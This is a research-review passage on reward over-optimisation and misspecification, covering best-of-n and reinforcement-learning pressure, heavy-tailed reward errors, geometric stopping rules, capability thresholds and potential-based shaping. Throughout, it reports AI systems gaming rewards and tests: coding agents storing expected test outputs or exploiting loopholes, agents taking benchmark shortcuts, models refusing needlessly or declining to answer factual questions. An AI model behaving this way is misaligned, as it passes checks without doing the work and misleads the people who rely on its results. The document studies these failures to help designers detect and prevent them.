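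The methods also differ in the range of answers they can reach. Best-of-n can return only what the starting model produces in n attempts, while reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of answer common and then build on it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used both methods on small models with the same reward models, and measured how much of the rise in training reward had no matching rise in the gold score. In one pairing, formatting such as headings and lists accounted for 35% of this excess after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, but none of it with best-of-n.

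In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the training reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The gold score followed the same curve as it did without the penalty but levelled off sooner, much as if training had stopped early. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to the PPO settings.

### How pressure changes the odds

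Write λ (lambda) for the weight of the KL penalty. The policy with the highest penalised reward gives answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the training reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any other policy, the penalised reward falls short of the maximum by λ times that policy's KL divergence from this one.

Dividing the formula for an exploit by the formula for an honest answer removes Z:

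odds of exploit to honest = starting odds × e^(reward gap/λ)

Suppose the starting model produces one exploit for every eight honest answers, and an exploit earns 0.2 more reward than an honest answer. Exploits become more common than honest answers when e^(0.2/λ) exceeds 8, or when 1/λ exceeds log 8 / 0.2, which is about 10.4. Here, 1/λ is a natural measure of optimisation pressure.

If the model gave only good answers and exploits, any increase in optimisation pressure would make the policy worse. The policy can improve before it gets worse only if there are also poor answers for training to remove. Suppose the starting model gives 91% poor answers, 8% good answers and 1% exploits, which earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 respectively. Only the good answers are useful to the designer.

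| Pressure (1/λ) | Poor | Good | Exploit | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 46% | 44% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 6 | 6% | 66% | 28% | 0.81 |
| 10.4 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0% | 13% | 87% | 0.97 |

Good answers become more common while their reward is above the average, and less common once the average passes 0.8, at a pressure of about 6. The designer's score is therefore already falling when the exploit overtakes at a pressure of 10.4.

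Making the exploit rarer at the start raises the threshold only slowly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds. If the starting odds are 1 to 8 million, the exploit overtakes at a pressure of about 79, less than eight times the pressure needed when they are 1 to 8. However, a learner may never come across an exploit that rare in a short training run, as with the faulty sensor in the corridor.

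### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward contains occasional enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the training reward as the designer's score plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward but almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no improvement in the designer's score.

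For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that instead produces them once in 100 answers raises the average reward by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Errors above 100,000 have the same effect if they occur just once in 10,000 answers, at a KL divergence of about 0.002.

The odds formula gives the same result. If an exploit has starting odds of 1 to t³ against an honest answer and earns t more reward, it overtakes the honest answer when 1/λ passes 3 log t / t. This threshold is about 0.02 for t = 1,000 and approaches zero as t grows, so a sufficiently extreme exploit can overcome any penalty. With normally distributed errors, extreme values are so rare that larger exploits need more optimisation pressure.

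Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is instead light-tailed and unrelated to the quality of the answer, weakening the penalty raises the designer's score without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues work out a similar case in which the noise is normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of any gain in training reward is a gain in gold score, and the gold score never falls.

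The falls in their experiments must therefore have another cause, probably errors that depend on the kind of answer. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the reward model gives them higher scores even where extra length no longer helps.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their rewards were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. An automated search for extreme rewards also found none large enough to defeat a KL penalty. Their theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them, and an answer with a probability of one in 10¹⁵ would almost certainly never come up.

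Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can also change the task. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a moderately large one.

### Measurements since 2022

Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

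The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, had about the same error, so there is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than there is for the exact shape of the curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. They assume that the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the developer has M comparisons. The average gain is then at most

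σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit rises with the square root of the KL divergence until the data can support no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons raise that point by only about 2.3, which for best-of-n corresponds to ten times as many samples.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), both for best-of-n and for an approximation of the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In several settings, log M fitted about as well. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning.

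Other studies from 2026 did train with reinforcement learning, and some found steep falls. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini to check each answer against its own list of criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also graded answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points between its peak, near step 200, and step 600.

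*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent's reward gave separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well supported, and for correct formatting. The training score rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers later doubled the maximum output length, but the collapse recurred.

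When Wang and colleagues trained with a small KL penalty, the gold score levelled off instead of falling. In one run, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in training reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score, depending on the pairing of language model and reward model. In a run with a looser penalty, the gold score fell further from its peak than in runs with tighter penalties, but still by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

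An average score can stay flat while a model's behaviour changes seriously. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama model in this study left 21% of a set of factual questions unanswered. After training with a Llama-based reward model, it left 98% unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) likewise describes over-optimisation in a legal model as partly a switch to a different kind of output, not just a loss of ability.

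The same amount of training can be harmless with one reward but badly damage the model with another. *MEND* (2026) trained an image generator for 200 updates on each of two rewards. With PickScore, a model of people's preferences between images, scores from other evaluators improved and then mostly levelled off. With a predictor of aesthetic ratings, the training reward rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other evaluator's score collapsed.

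### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski and colleagues explain why the objective can rise and then fall even in small problems with no reward model. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return rises as its point moves in that direction.

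Suppose the training reward and the designer's objective point in directions 30 degrees apart. Moving straight along the training reward raises both. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face. The new direction still raises the training reward, but if it is more than 90 degrees from the objective, the objective falls. Each turn also takes the path further from the direction of the training reward, so a fall in the objective becomes more likely as training goes on.

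This leads to a stopping rule that needs only an upper limit θ (theta) on the angle between the two rewards, and no measurements of the objective. Under this rule, training stops when the training reward gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the gain from moving straight along the training reward. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half that gain. Below the threshold, the path is more than 60 degrees from the training reward and could be more than 90 degrees from the objective.

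The researchers tried about 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings. The objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, and the rule prevented every fall. However, it stops training when any objective within the angle might fall, even if the real one is still rising. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable objective, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ. Estimating the frequencies also takes a lot of resources in a large task.

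### Adequate up to a limit

With the learner otherwise fixed, a reward is adequate over the range of optimisation pressure where the average score on the objective is at or above the designer's bar. In the best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, a bar of 0.75 gives a range of d from 1 to 3, or from about 7 to 22,000 samples. A description of this range should include the minimum as well as the maximum, because with five samples the reward has not yet improved the answers enough. If the bar is above 1, the reward is inadequate at every n.

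The limit on optimisation should be in units that suit the method, such as n for best-of-n, or the number of steps and the penalty weight for reinforcement learning. A KL divergence limit based on best-of-n experiments would probably be too strict for PPO, and no KL divergence limit is safe when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

Early stopping can keep training within the range if the peak score is high enough and the developer can tell when the score is falling. In the science runs by Yang and colleagues, the policy trained on the ordinary reward peaked at 67.5% and then dropped to about 46%. Runs that randomly left out some of the criteria at each step fell less, ending near 53%. Keeping the ordinary policy from its peak would have given a better result than that, though the runs with criteria left out had slightly higher peaks.

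The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but it only had to grade occasional tests. A developer who picks the best of many checkpoints should also score that checkpoint again on new questions, since the highest of many noisy scores is probably a little too high by chance.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose n for best-of-n sampling, using a set of answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score. The method relies on a theorem that, as n grows, the true score either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if the reward model ranks it in the top 10% but not the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. The chance of getting a good answer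 then rises, falls and rises again, from 9% with one sample to 70% with 20, 6% with 500 and almost 100% with 100,000.

A single peak is guaranteed if quality rises and then falls as the reward score increases. This is plausible for many reward models, but a developer would have to check. The theorem also allows for cases where any optimisation lowers the true score, so the starting model is the best policy.

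The measurements also have to cover the behaviour the designer cares about. The average gold score that Wang and colleagues tracked gave no reason to stop the Llama run, even though the model had almost stopped answering factual questions. Testing the model separately on those questions during training could have shown when to stop.

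## More capable learners on the same reward

Training for longer or choosing from more answers puts more pressure on the same learner. A developer can also keep the reward and train a more capable learner on it, such as a larger network or an agent with better sensors. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tried this with nine flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They call what they varied "optimization power" and define it as the set of policies an agent can effectively search, so it is closer to search range than to optimisation pressure.

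### Nine flawed rewards

The rewards come from four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Some rewards give the wrong weight to something the designer cares about. Others measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing over too small an area.

The researchers trained networks of different sizes on each reward and scored the resulting policies on the designer's objective. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

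| Task | Designer's objective | Flaw in the training reward | Did larger networks lower the objective? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
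| Pandemic | Health, economy and political cost | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Survival and smooth flying | Penalises jerky flying too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | A high game score | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost of treatment | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

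Larger networks lowered the designer's score with five of the nine rewards, and the drop was sudden in four of those cases. The other four rewards were also flawed, but larger networks did not lower the designer's score with them.

The penalty for shooting in Riverraid is one of the harmless flaws, even though the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, and the plane also earns points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane alive but frozen at the start of the level.

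Whether a larger network did harm also depends on what the designer wants. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored worse on the objective because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem ill. A designer who cared only about health and the economy would have preferred the larger networks.

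In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. At those prices, the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than they saved by preventing visits, which matters to a patient who is short of money.

Most of the flawed rewards would have passed a simple check of whether they correlated with the objective. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs each of two policies, one from the start of training and the one with the highest training reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but usually still high. It was negative only for the reward based on average speed.

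### How stopping a car raised the average speed

In that task, cars on a ramp try to merge onto a busy highway. The policy controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. For each car it controls, the policy receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets that car's acceleration. The simulated drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front.

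Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. The highway cars then kept their speed, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed went up. But the people in the stopped cars never arrived, so the average commute got much longer.

Suppose there are 20 cars, one of them on the ramp, and each has 1,800 metres to go. If the ramp car merges, all 20 drive at 18 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 20 metres per second and arrive after 90 seconds, while the stopped car is still there when the simulation ends at 600 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed from 18 to 19 metres per second but also raises the average commute from 100 to 115.5 seconds.

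Even a tiny network should be able to stop a car by braking constantly, and the researchers' trusted reference policy for this task had just four hidden units. The smaller networks therefore probably could have represented the exploit, but training didn't lead them to it.

### Capability thresholds

In each of the four cases with a sudden shift, the training reward rose sharply and the objective fell sharply at some network size. The planner in the corridor with the faulty sensor has a similar threshold, since one extra step of foresight is enough to switch it from working to exploiting the sensor.

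Failures that begin at a threshold are hard to predict, because results on one side of it may show no decline. Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise a bad policy once it existed, by comparing the policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. They tried three detectors on five of the rewards. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one reward.

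The researchers also varied capability in three other ways:

- **Training steps.** In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a reward that penalised jerky flying too little. The objective rose at first and then fell.
- **Action precision.** In traffic, they rounded the acceleration more or less coarsely. With finer control, the objective fell while the training reward stayed about the same.
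- **Observation quality.** In the pandemic, they tested more of the population at random, so the agent had better information about infections. The objective fell slightly, again with no clear change in training reward.

The Riverraid reward appears to be the same one that caused no harm as networks grew. If so, a reward can remain adequate under one kind of improvement in the learner and fail under another. The results for precision and observation also don't fit the usual picture of exploitation, because the more capable agents earned no more training reward than the less capable ones. They seem to have learned different policies that earned about as much reward but served the designer's goals less well.

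### A coding reward with loopholes

These were small networks trained from scratch. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran a comparable experiment with language models that write programs. The training reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes, and the objective was the share it passed in a complete suite. The models received only the problem statement, with no description of the tests or the loopholes.

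The main experiment used GRPO to train a Qwen coding model with 14 billion parameters (14B). Its pass rate on the training tests climbed to 0.86. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and fell to 0.12.

The researchers counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the training tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. Exploits eventually made up about 65% of the model's answers, but they didn't become common until about step 164, well after the peak. Between the peak and that step, the model wrote more programs that passed the training tests without exploiting them but passed only some of the complete tests. Part of the decline therefore began before exploits became common.

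In an appendix, the researchers repeat the experiment with other model sizes, using the same reward and training budget. They also gave each model a fixed set of exploiting programs and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. The table gives the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well.

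| Model size | Answers that were exploits after training | Exploits the model could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8% | 10% |
| 7B | 48% | 62% |
| 14B | 65% | 78% |

The experimental setup also lists a 32B model, but the appendix discusses no result for it. The published trend therefore stops at 14B and doesn't show whether a larger model would exploit more or would solve enough problems honestly to exploit less.

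The results also don't show that the reward was adequate for the 1.5B model, because the appendix doesn't report how many problems each size solved. A model that writes few exploits may also write few correct programs. In that case, the reward failed for both the small model, which got too weak a signal from it, and the large ones, which exploited it.

In the main experiment, the model could explain more than 35% of the exploits by around step 124, about 40 steps before exploits became common. But this ability didn't determine how much a model exploited the reward. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters could explain 82% of the exploits, more than any other model in the appendix, yet it exploited less than the other instruction-tuned models of about its size.

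A learner's history also mattered. Beigi and colleagues switched the 14B model to the complete tests when 40% of its answers were exploits. Exploits fell to 3%, though the model could still explain them about as well as before. After 80 steps they switched it back to the flawed reward, and exploits were common again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who looked only at the current exploit rate might have thought this model was as safe to train on the flawed reward as a fresh one.

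### Larger models that exploited less

Other experiments with a fixed reward suggest the opposite. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. A much larger model from the same family judged the responses and counted some as exploitation, such as needless refusals and answers that ignored the question.

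One reward scored little besides whether the model answered or refused. Another also compared the answer's wording with that of a reference answer. The last column of the table gives the average change in quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, from the starting model to the model trained on the better reward.

| Model size | Exploitation, decision-only reward | Exploitation, reward that also checks words | Change in quality, reward that also checks words |
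|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Larger models exploited both rewards less, but training on the decision-only reward still lowered average answer quality, by 0.98 points at 2B and 0.64 at 32B. The judge scored 54.9% of the trained 32B model's answers below those of its starting model. With the better reward, 26.4% of the 32B model's answers got worse, though the average improved.

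The reward formulas may explain why size helped with one problem and not the other. The decision-only reward gives 3 for refusing a dangerous question and −3 for answering it, and −1.5 for refusing a harmless question and 1.5 for answering it. Compared with answering, refusing therefore gains 6 points if the question is dangerous and loses 3 if it is harmless. To maximize its expected reward, a model should refuse whenever it puts the chance of danger above one third. A model that is better at telling the two kinds of question apart faces fewer doubtful cases, so it has less reason to refuse harmless questions.

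But the same reward gives no credit for a correct or useful answer. It subtracts 0.01 for each word and adds 0.1 if the reply has more than five, so the highest-scoring reply to a harmless question is any six words that aren't a refusal, even for a learner that is very good at recognising danger.

The effect of size also depended on the algorithm. In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues used a reward that, whatever the question, gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other answers. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, exploitation fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. With RLOO it stayed at 67% to 68%, and with GRPO between 48% and 53%. Repeating the refusal sentence every time maximises this reward, so the models that exploited it less had optimised it less completely.

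The models and the judge all come from one family, so the judge may share some of the models' weaknesses. The exploitation rates are for the trained models and don't isolate the effect of training, so a small model's higher rate may partly reflect a poorer starting point. The comparisons with the starting models don't have that problem.

In experiments with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues found that a language model's size had almost no effect on over-optimisation. They trained models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters on the same reward. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less from training, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between training reward and gold score was also nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner. One explanation they offer is that it only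 imitates the human demonstrations more accurately to begin with, and does not search any harder for outputs the reward model scores highly.

The experiments compared two learner sizes, one five times larger than the other, and gave similar results with a larger reward model. They would not have revealed a threshold above 6 billion parameters.

### The race between honest and exploiting answers

As learners become more capable, they get better both at doing the task and at exploiting the reward. Whether a flawed reward is adequate can depend on which ability improves faster.

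In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus a bonus for speed, and an incorrect one earned nothing. A 7B model often submitted the existing reference program as its answer and failed to learn the task. The researchers think these were probably the only answers that earned it any reward.

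GRPO makes that situation worse. How strongly it reinforces an answer depends on the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 answers get zero reward and one exploit gets a positive reward. The exploit's advantage is then about 3.9, however small its reward. If eight honest answers get the same reward as the exploit, its advantage is only about 0.9, and GRPO reinforces each honest answer equally strongly.

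Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32B model, which could write working kernels from the start. It exploited the reward less, but it sometimes optimised only the easy parts of a task and left the important part to existing code. They then tightened the checks so that such answers received no reward. They don't report exploitation rates, and the improvement can't be credited to the model alone because the reward also changed.

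The share of rewarded answers that are exploits depends on how often a model earns the reward honestly as well as how often it exploits it. If 1% of a model's answers earn the reward honestly and 2% earn it by an exploit, two thirds of the rewarded answers are exploits. If a more capable model earns the reward honestly in 40% of its answers and by an exploit in 5%, only one ninth are exploits, although it exploits the reward two and a half times as often.

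Training can widen the difference. In a simple model of policy-gradient training, answers are honest, exploiting or unrewarded, each kind has its own adjustable number, and both rewarded kinds earn 1. The logarithm of e/h then changes at a rate proportional to

(e − h) × (1 − h − e)

so the more common kind pulls further ahead for as long as some answers go unrewarded. The table follows three learners until 90% of their answers earn the reward.

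| Learner | Honest at the start | Exploits at the start | Exploits among rewarded answers at the start | Exploits among rewarded answers later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1% | 2% | 67% | 94% |
| Stronger | 40% | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| Stronger, on a harder task | 4% | 5% | 56% | 72% |

By this calculation, the same reward teaches the weaker learner to exploit it and the stronger one to do the task. On harder problems, the stronger learner also learns to exploit the reward. The exact percentages mean little because real networks share parameters between kinds of answer, but an early lead for one kind of answer would plausibly grow whenever training reinforces what the model already does.

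The calculation assumes that honest work can earn as much reward as an exploit. This is true of programming tests, since no exploit can do better than a correct program, which passes them all. But in the case of the merging cars, stopping on the ramp earns more than any honest way of merging, so a learner's skill at merging only delays the exploit. An exploit that earns more can become more common than honest answers even if it starts out much rarer, as the odds formula for optimisation pressure also implies.

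In the coding results from Beigi and colleagues, honest and exploiting programs could earn the same reward, yet the model still came to favor exploits. One possible explanation is that the problems differ in difficulty while a loophole works on all of them. At its best, the 14B model passed about half of the complete tests, so on many problems an exploit may have been its only way to earn a full reward. Once training had made exploits common on those problems, the model could also use them on problems it was able to solve. That would explain why its pass rate on the complete tests fell to 0.12.

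Exploitation might therefore rise with capability and then fall. A very weak model would find neither the solution nor the loophole, a somewhat stronger one would find the loophole, and a still stronger one could usually solve the task without it. This fits the results if the coding study covers the rise and the image study covers the fall, but none of these studies tested a single reward across the whole range of capability. There is also no reason to expect a fall where exploits earn more reward than real solutions.

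### Tests of finished models

Pan et al., Beigi et al., Yao et al. and Gao et al. each held a reward fixed and trained different learners on it. Most other evidence comes from tests of finished models, which different developers trained on different rewards. These tests can show whether a model exploits a task it is given, but not how a particular training reward would have worked with another learner. Some of them are still relevant to the race.

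In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step jobs such as processing data or searching logs. Each job had an honest solution and some shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or changing the code that measures the result. The models' instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

The benchmark includes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that share a design and pretraining. The developers gave R1-Zero reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, while V3's later training relied mainly on examples to imitate. V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero exploited 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

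The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, an obvious possible cause, because everything after pretraining differed between the two models. It doesn't isolate the effect of capability either. R1-Zero completed 81.2% of the tasks and V3 77.8%, a small difference compared with the one in exploitation.

Across the whole set, ability at the tasks was a poor predictor of how often a model cheated. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no recorded exploits. With the same shortcut available, OpenAI's o3 succeeded almost as often, at 87.9%, but exploited 11.8% of tasks.

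Thaman also made the tasks harder by adding data, distractions and tighter limits, while leaving the shortcuts as they were. A typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls (such as running a command or reading a file) to 23. All 13 models then exploited the shortcuts more often. The rate rose to 19.6% for o3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, an increase too small to be significant by itself.

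This is good evidence for one part of the race account, namely that models cheat more when honest work gets harder and cheating doesn't. The evidence comes from single attempts by models that were already trained, so it doesn't show how the balance would shift during training.

Making exploits harder, through stricter checks and restricted file access, reduced the average exploitation rate across models from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could evidently complete most of the tasks without exploits.

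Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that stronger models did better on a different measure. They asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which checked each feature separately. The researchers hid other tests, which used several features together, as the specification required. Their measure, the "reward hacking gap", was the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

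Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, and models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. But when every visible score is close to 100%, the gap is close to 100% minus the hidden score, so a smaller gap shows little more than that the model writes better software.

The gap also includes both cheating and honest failure. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. A more typical failure was a database that handled each type of query correctly but couldn't combine them. Weaker models produced more of these failures. The visible tests would mislead a user in either case, so the gap is a fair measure of how far to trust those tests, but it is little evidence of whether weaker models are more inclined to cheat.

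The few deliberate exploits could be extreme. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a program that stored the expected results of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it selected the exploit even though the agent could do a good part of the job honestly.

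More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the gap grew. In an earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, three leading models of late 2025 worked on speeding up kernels over 100 steps. The team counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up a full training job. The rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models ranked differently on the average gap between apparent and real improvement, which was largest for GPT-5.1-Codex.

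Measured exploitation rates also depend on what a test can detect. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. It treats the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a near-zero cheating rate in Thaman's benchmark, which shows that a capable model doesn't have to cheat often. Its 84.0% in the kernel study is compatible with this, because that study counted any speed-up that failed to carry over, whether or not the model had cheated. The benchmark can't show why the cheating rate was low. Claude Opus 4.5 may have been trained on rewards with fewer loopholes, found honest solutions more easily, or had extra training against cheating. Finding out how much the learner matters would require training several of the 13 models on the same reward.

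## Definitions of misspecification that name no learner

The evidence so far comes mostly from training an agent on a reward and looking at the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. A good reward fails the test if the algorithm can't optimise it, and a bad one passes if its flaw doesn't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user ranks outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and a learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's worst outcome.

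Theorists have tried to define agreement between a training reward and the designer's objective without mentioning training. Several of their definitions still make assumptions about the learner, such as that it finds the best policy or can reach only certain policies.

### Rewards with the same optimal policies

A lenient requirement is that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a way to add guidance to a reward without changing them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

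F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that has to pass through four places in a row to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100, every other move earns −1, and there is no discounting. Adding 3 for each move in the right direction creates the same flaw as the progress bonus in the maze. A move forward then earns 2 while a move back still earns −1, so the bicycle does best by going back and forth forever. If the four places instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −4. Going forward and back then earns −2 in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

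The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

Potentials avoid this because they cancel over a run. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses that potential when it leaves, so after T steps the added rewards come to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a long discounted run, the first term shrinks to zero, and the second depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Gleave and colleagues note that any other kind of added reward changes the optimal policies for some combination of reward and environment.

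The theorem is about optimal policies, which a real learner may not find. In the maze whose exit is 20 steps away, suppose the potential of each position is the best return available from there at a discount factor of 0.99. A step towards the exit then earns exactly 0, and any other move earns a small penalty. At the start, the penalty is about 0.008 for staying put and 0.016 for moving away. An agent with a discount factor of 0 can learn to walk straight out with this reward, although it wandered when the only reward was at the exit, and the two rewards have the same optimal policies at a discount factor of 0.99.

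Booth and colleagues also used optimal policies to check whether practitioners' rewards encoded the Hungry Thirsty task. They used value iteration, a planning method that is given the environment's rules and repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. They computed one policy from the practitioner's reward and another from the designer's metric, then ran both for 100 episodes to see whether they scored the same on the metric.

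This test needs no trained agent, but its result depends on the planner's settings. The planner used each participant's own discount factor, so the result applies to the reward and the discount factor together. The planner also stopped once its values were changing by less than 0.01. Suppose a participant had submitted the designer's metric divided by 1,000, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If the planner's values started at zero, none would change by more than 0.001 in the first round. The planner would stop before its values accounted for rewards more than a step or two ahead, and the submitted reward would probably fail the test.

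### Moving the help from the reward to the learner

Potential-based shaping can have the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates. Wiewiora (2011) compares two Q-learning agents in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that dates from 2003. One agent receives the shaping rewards in addition to the ordinary reward. The other receives only the ordinary reward, but its initial estimates for every action in state s are higher by the potential Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

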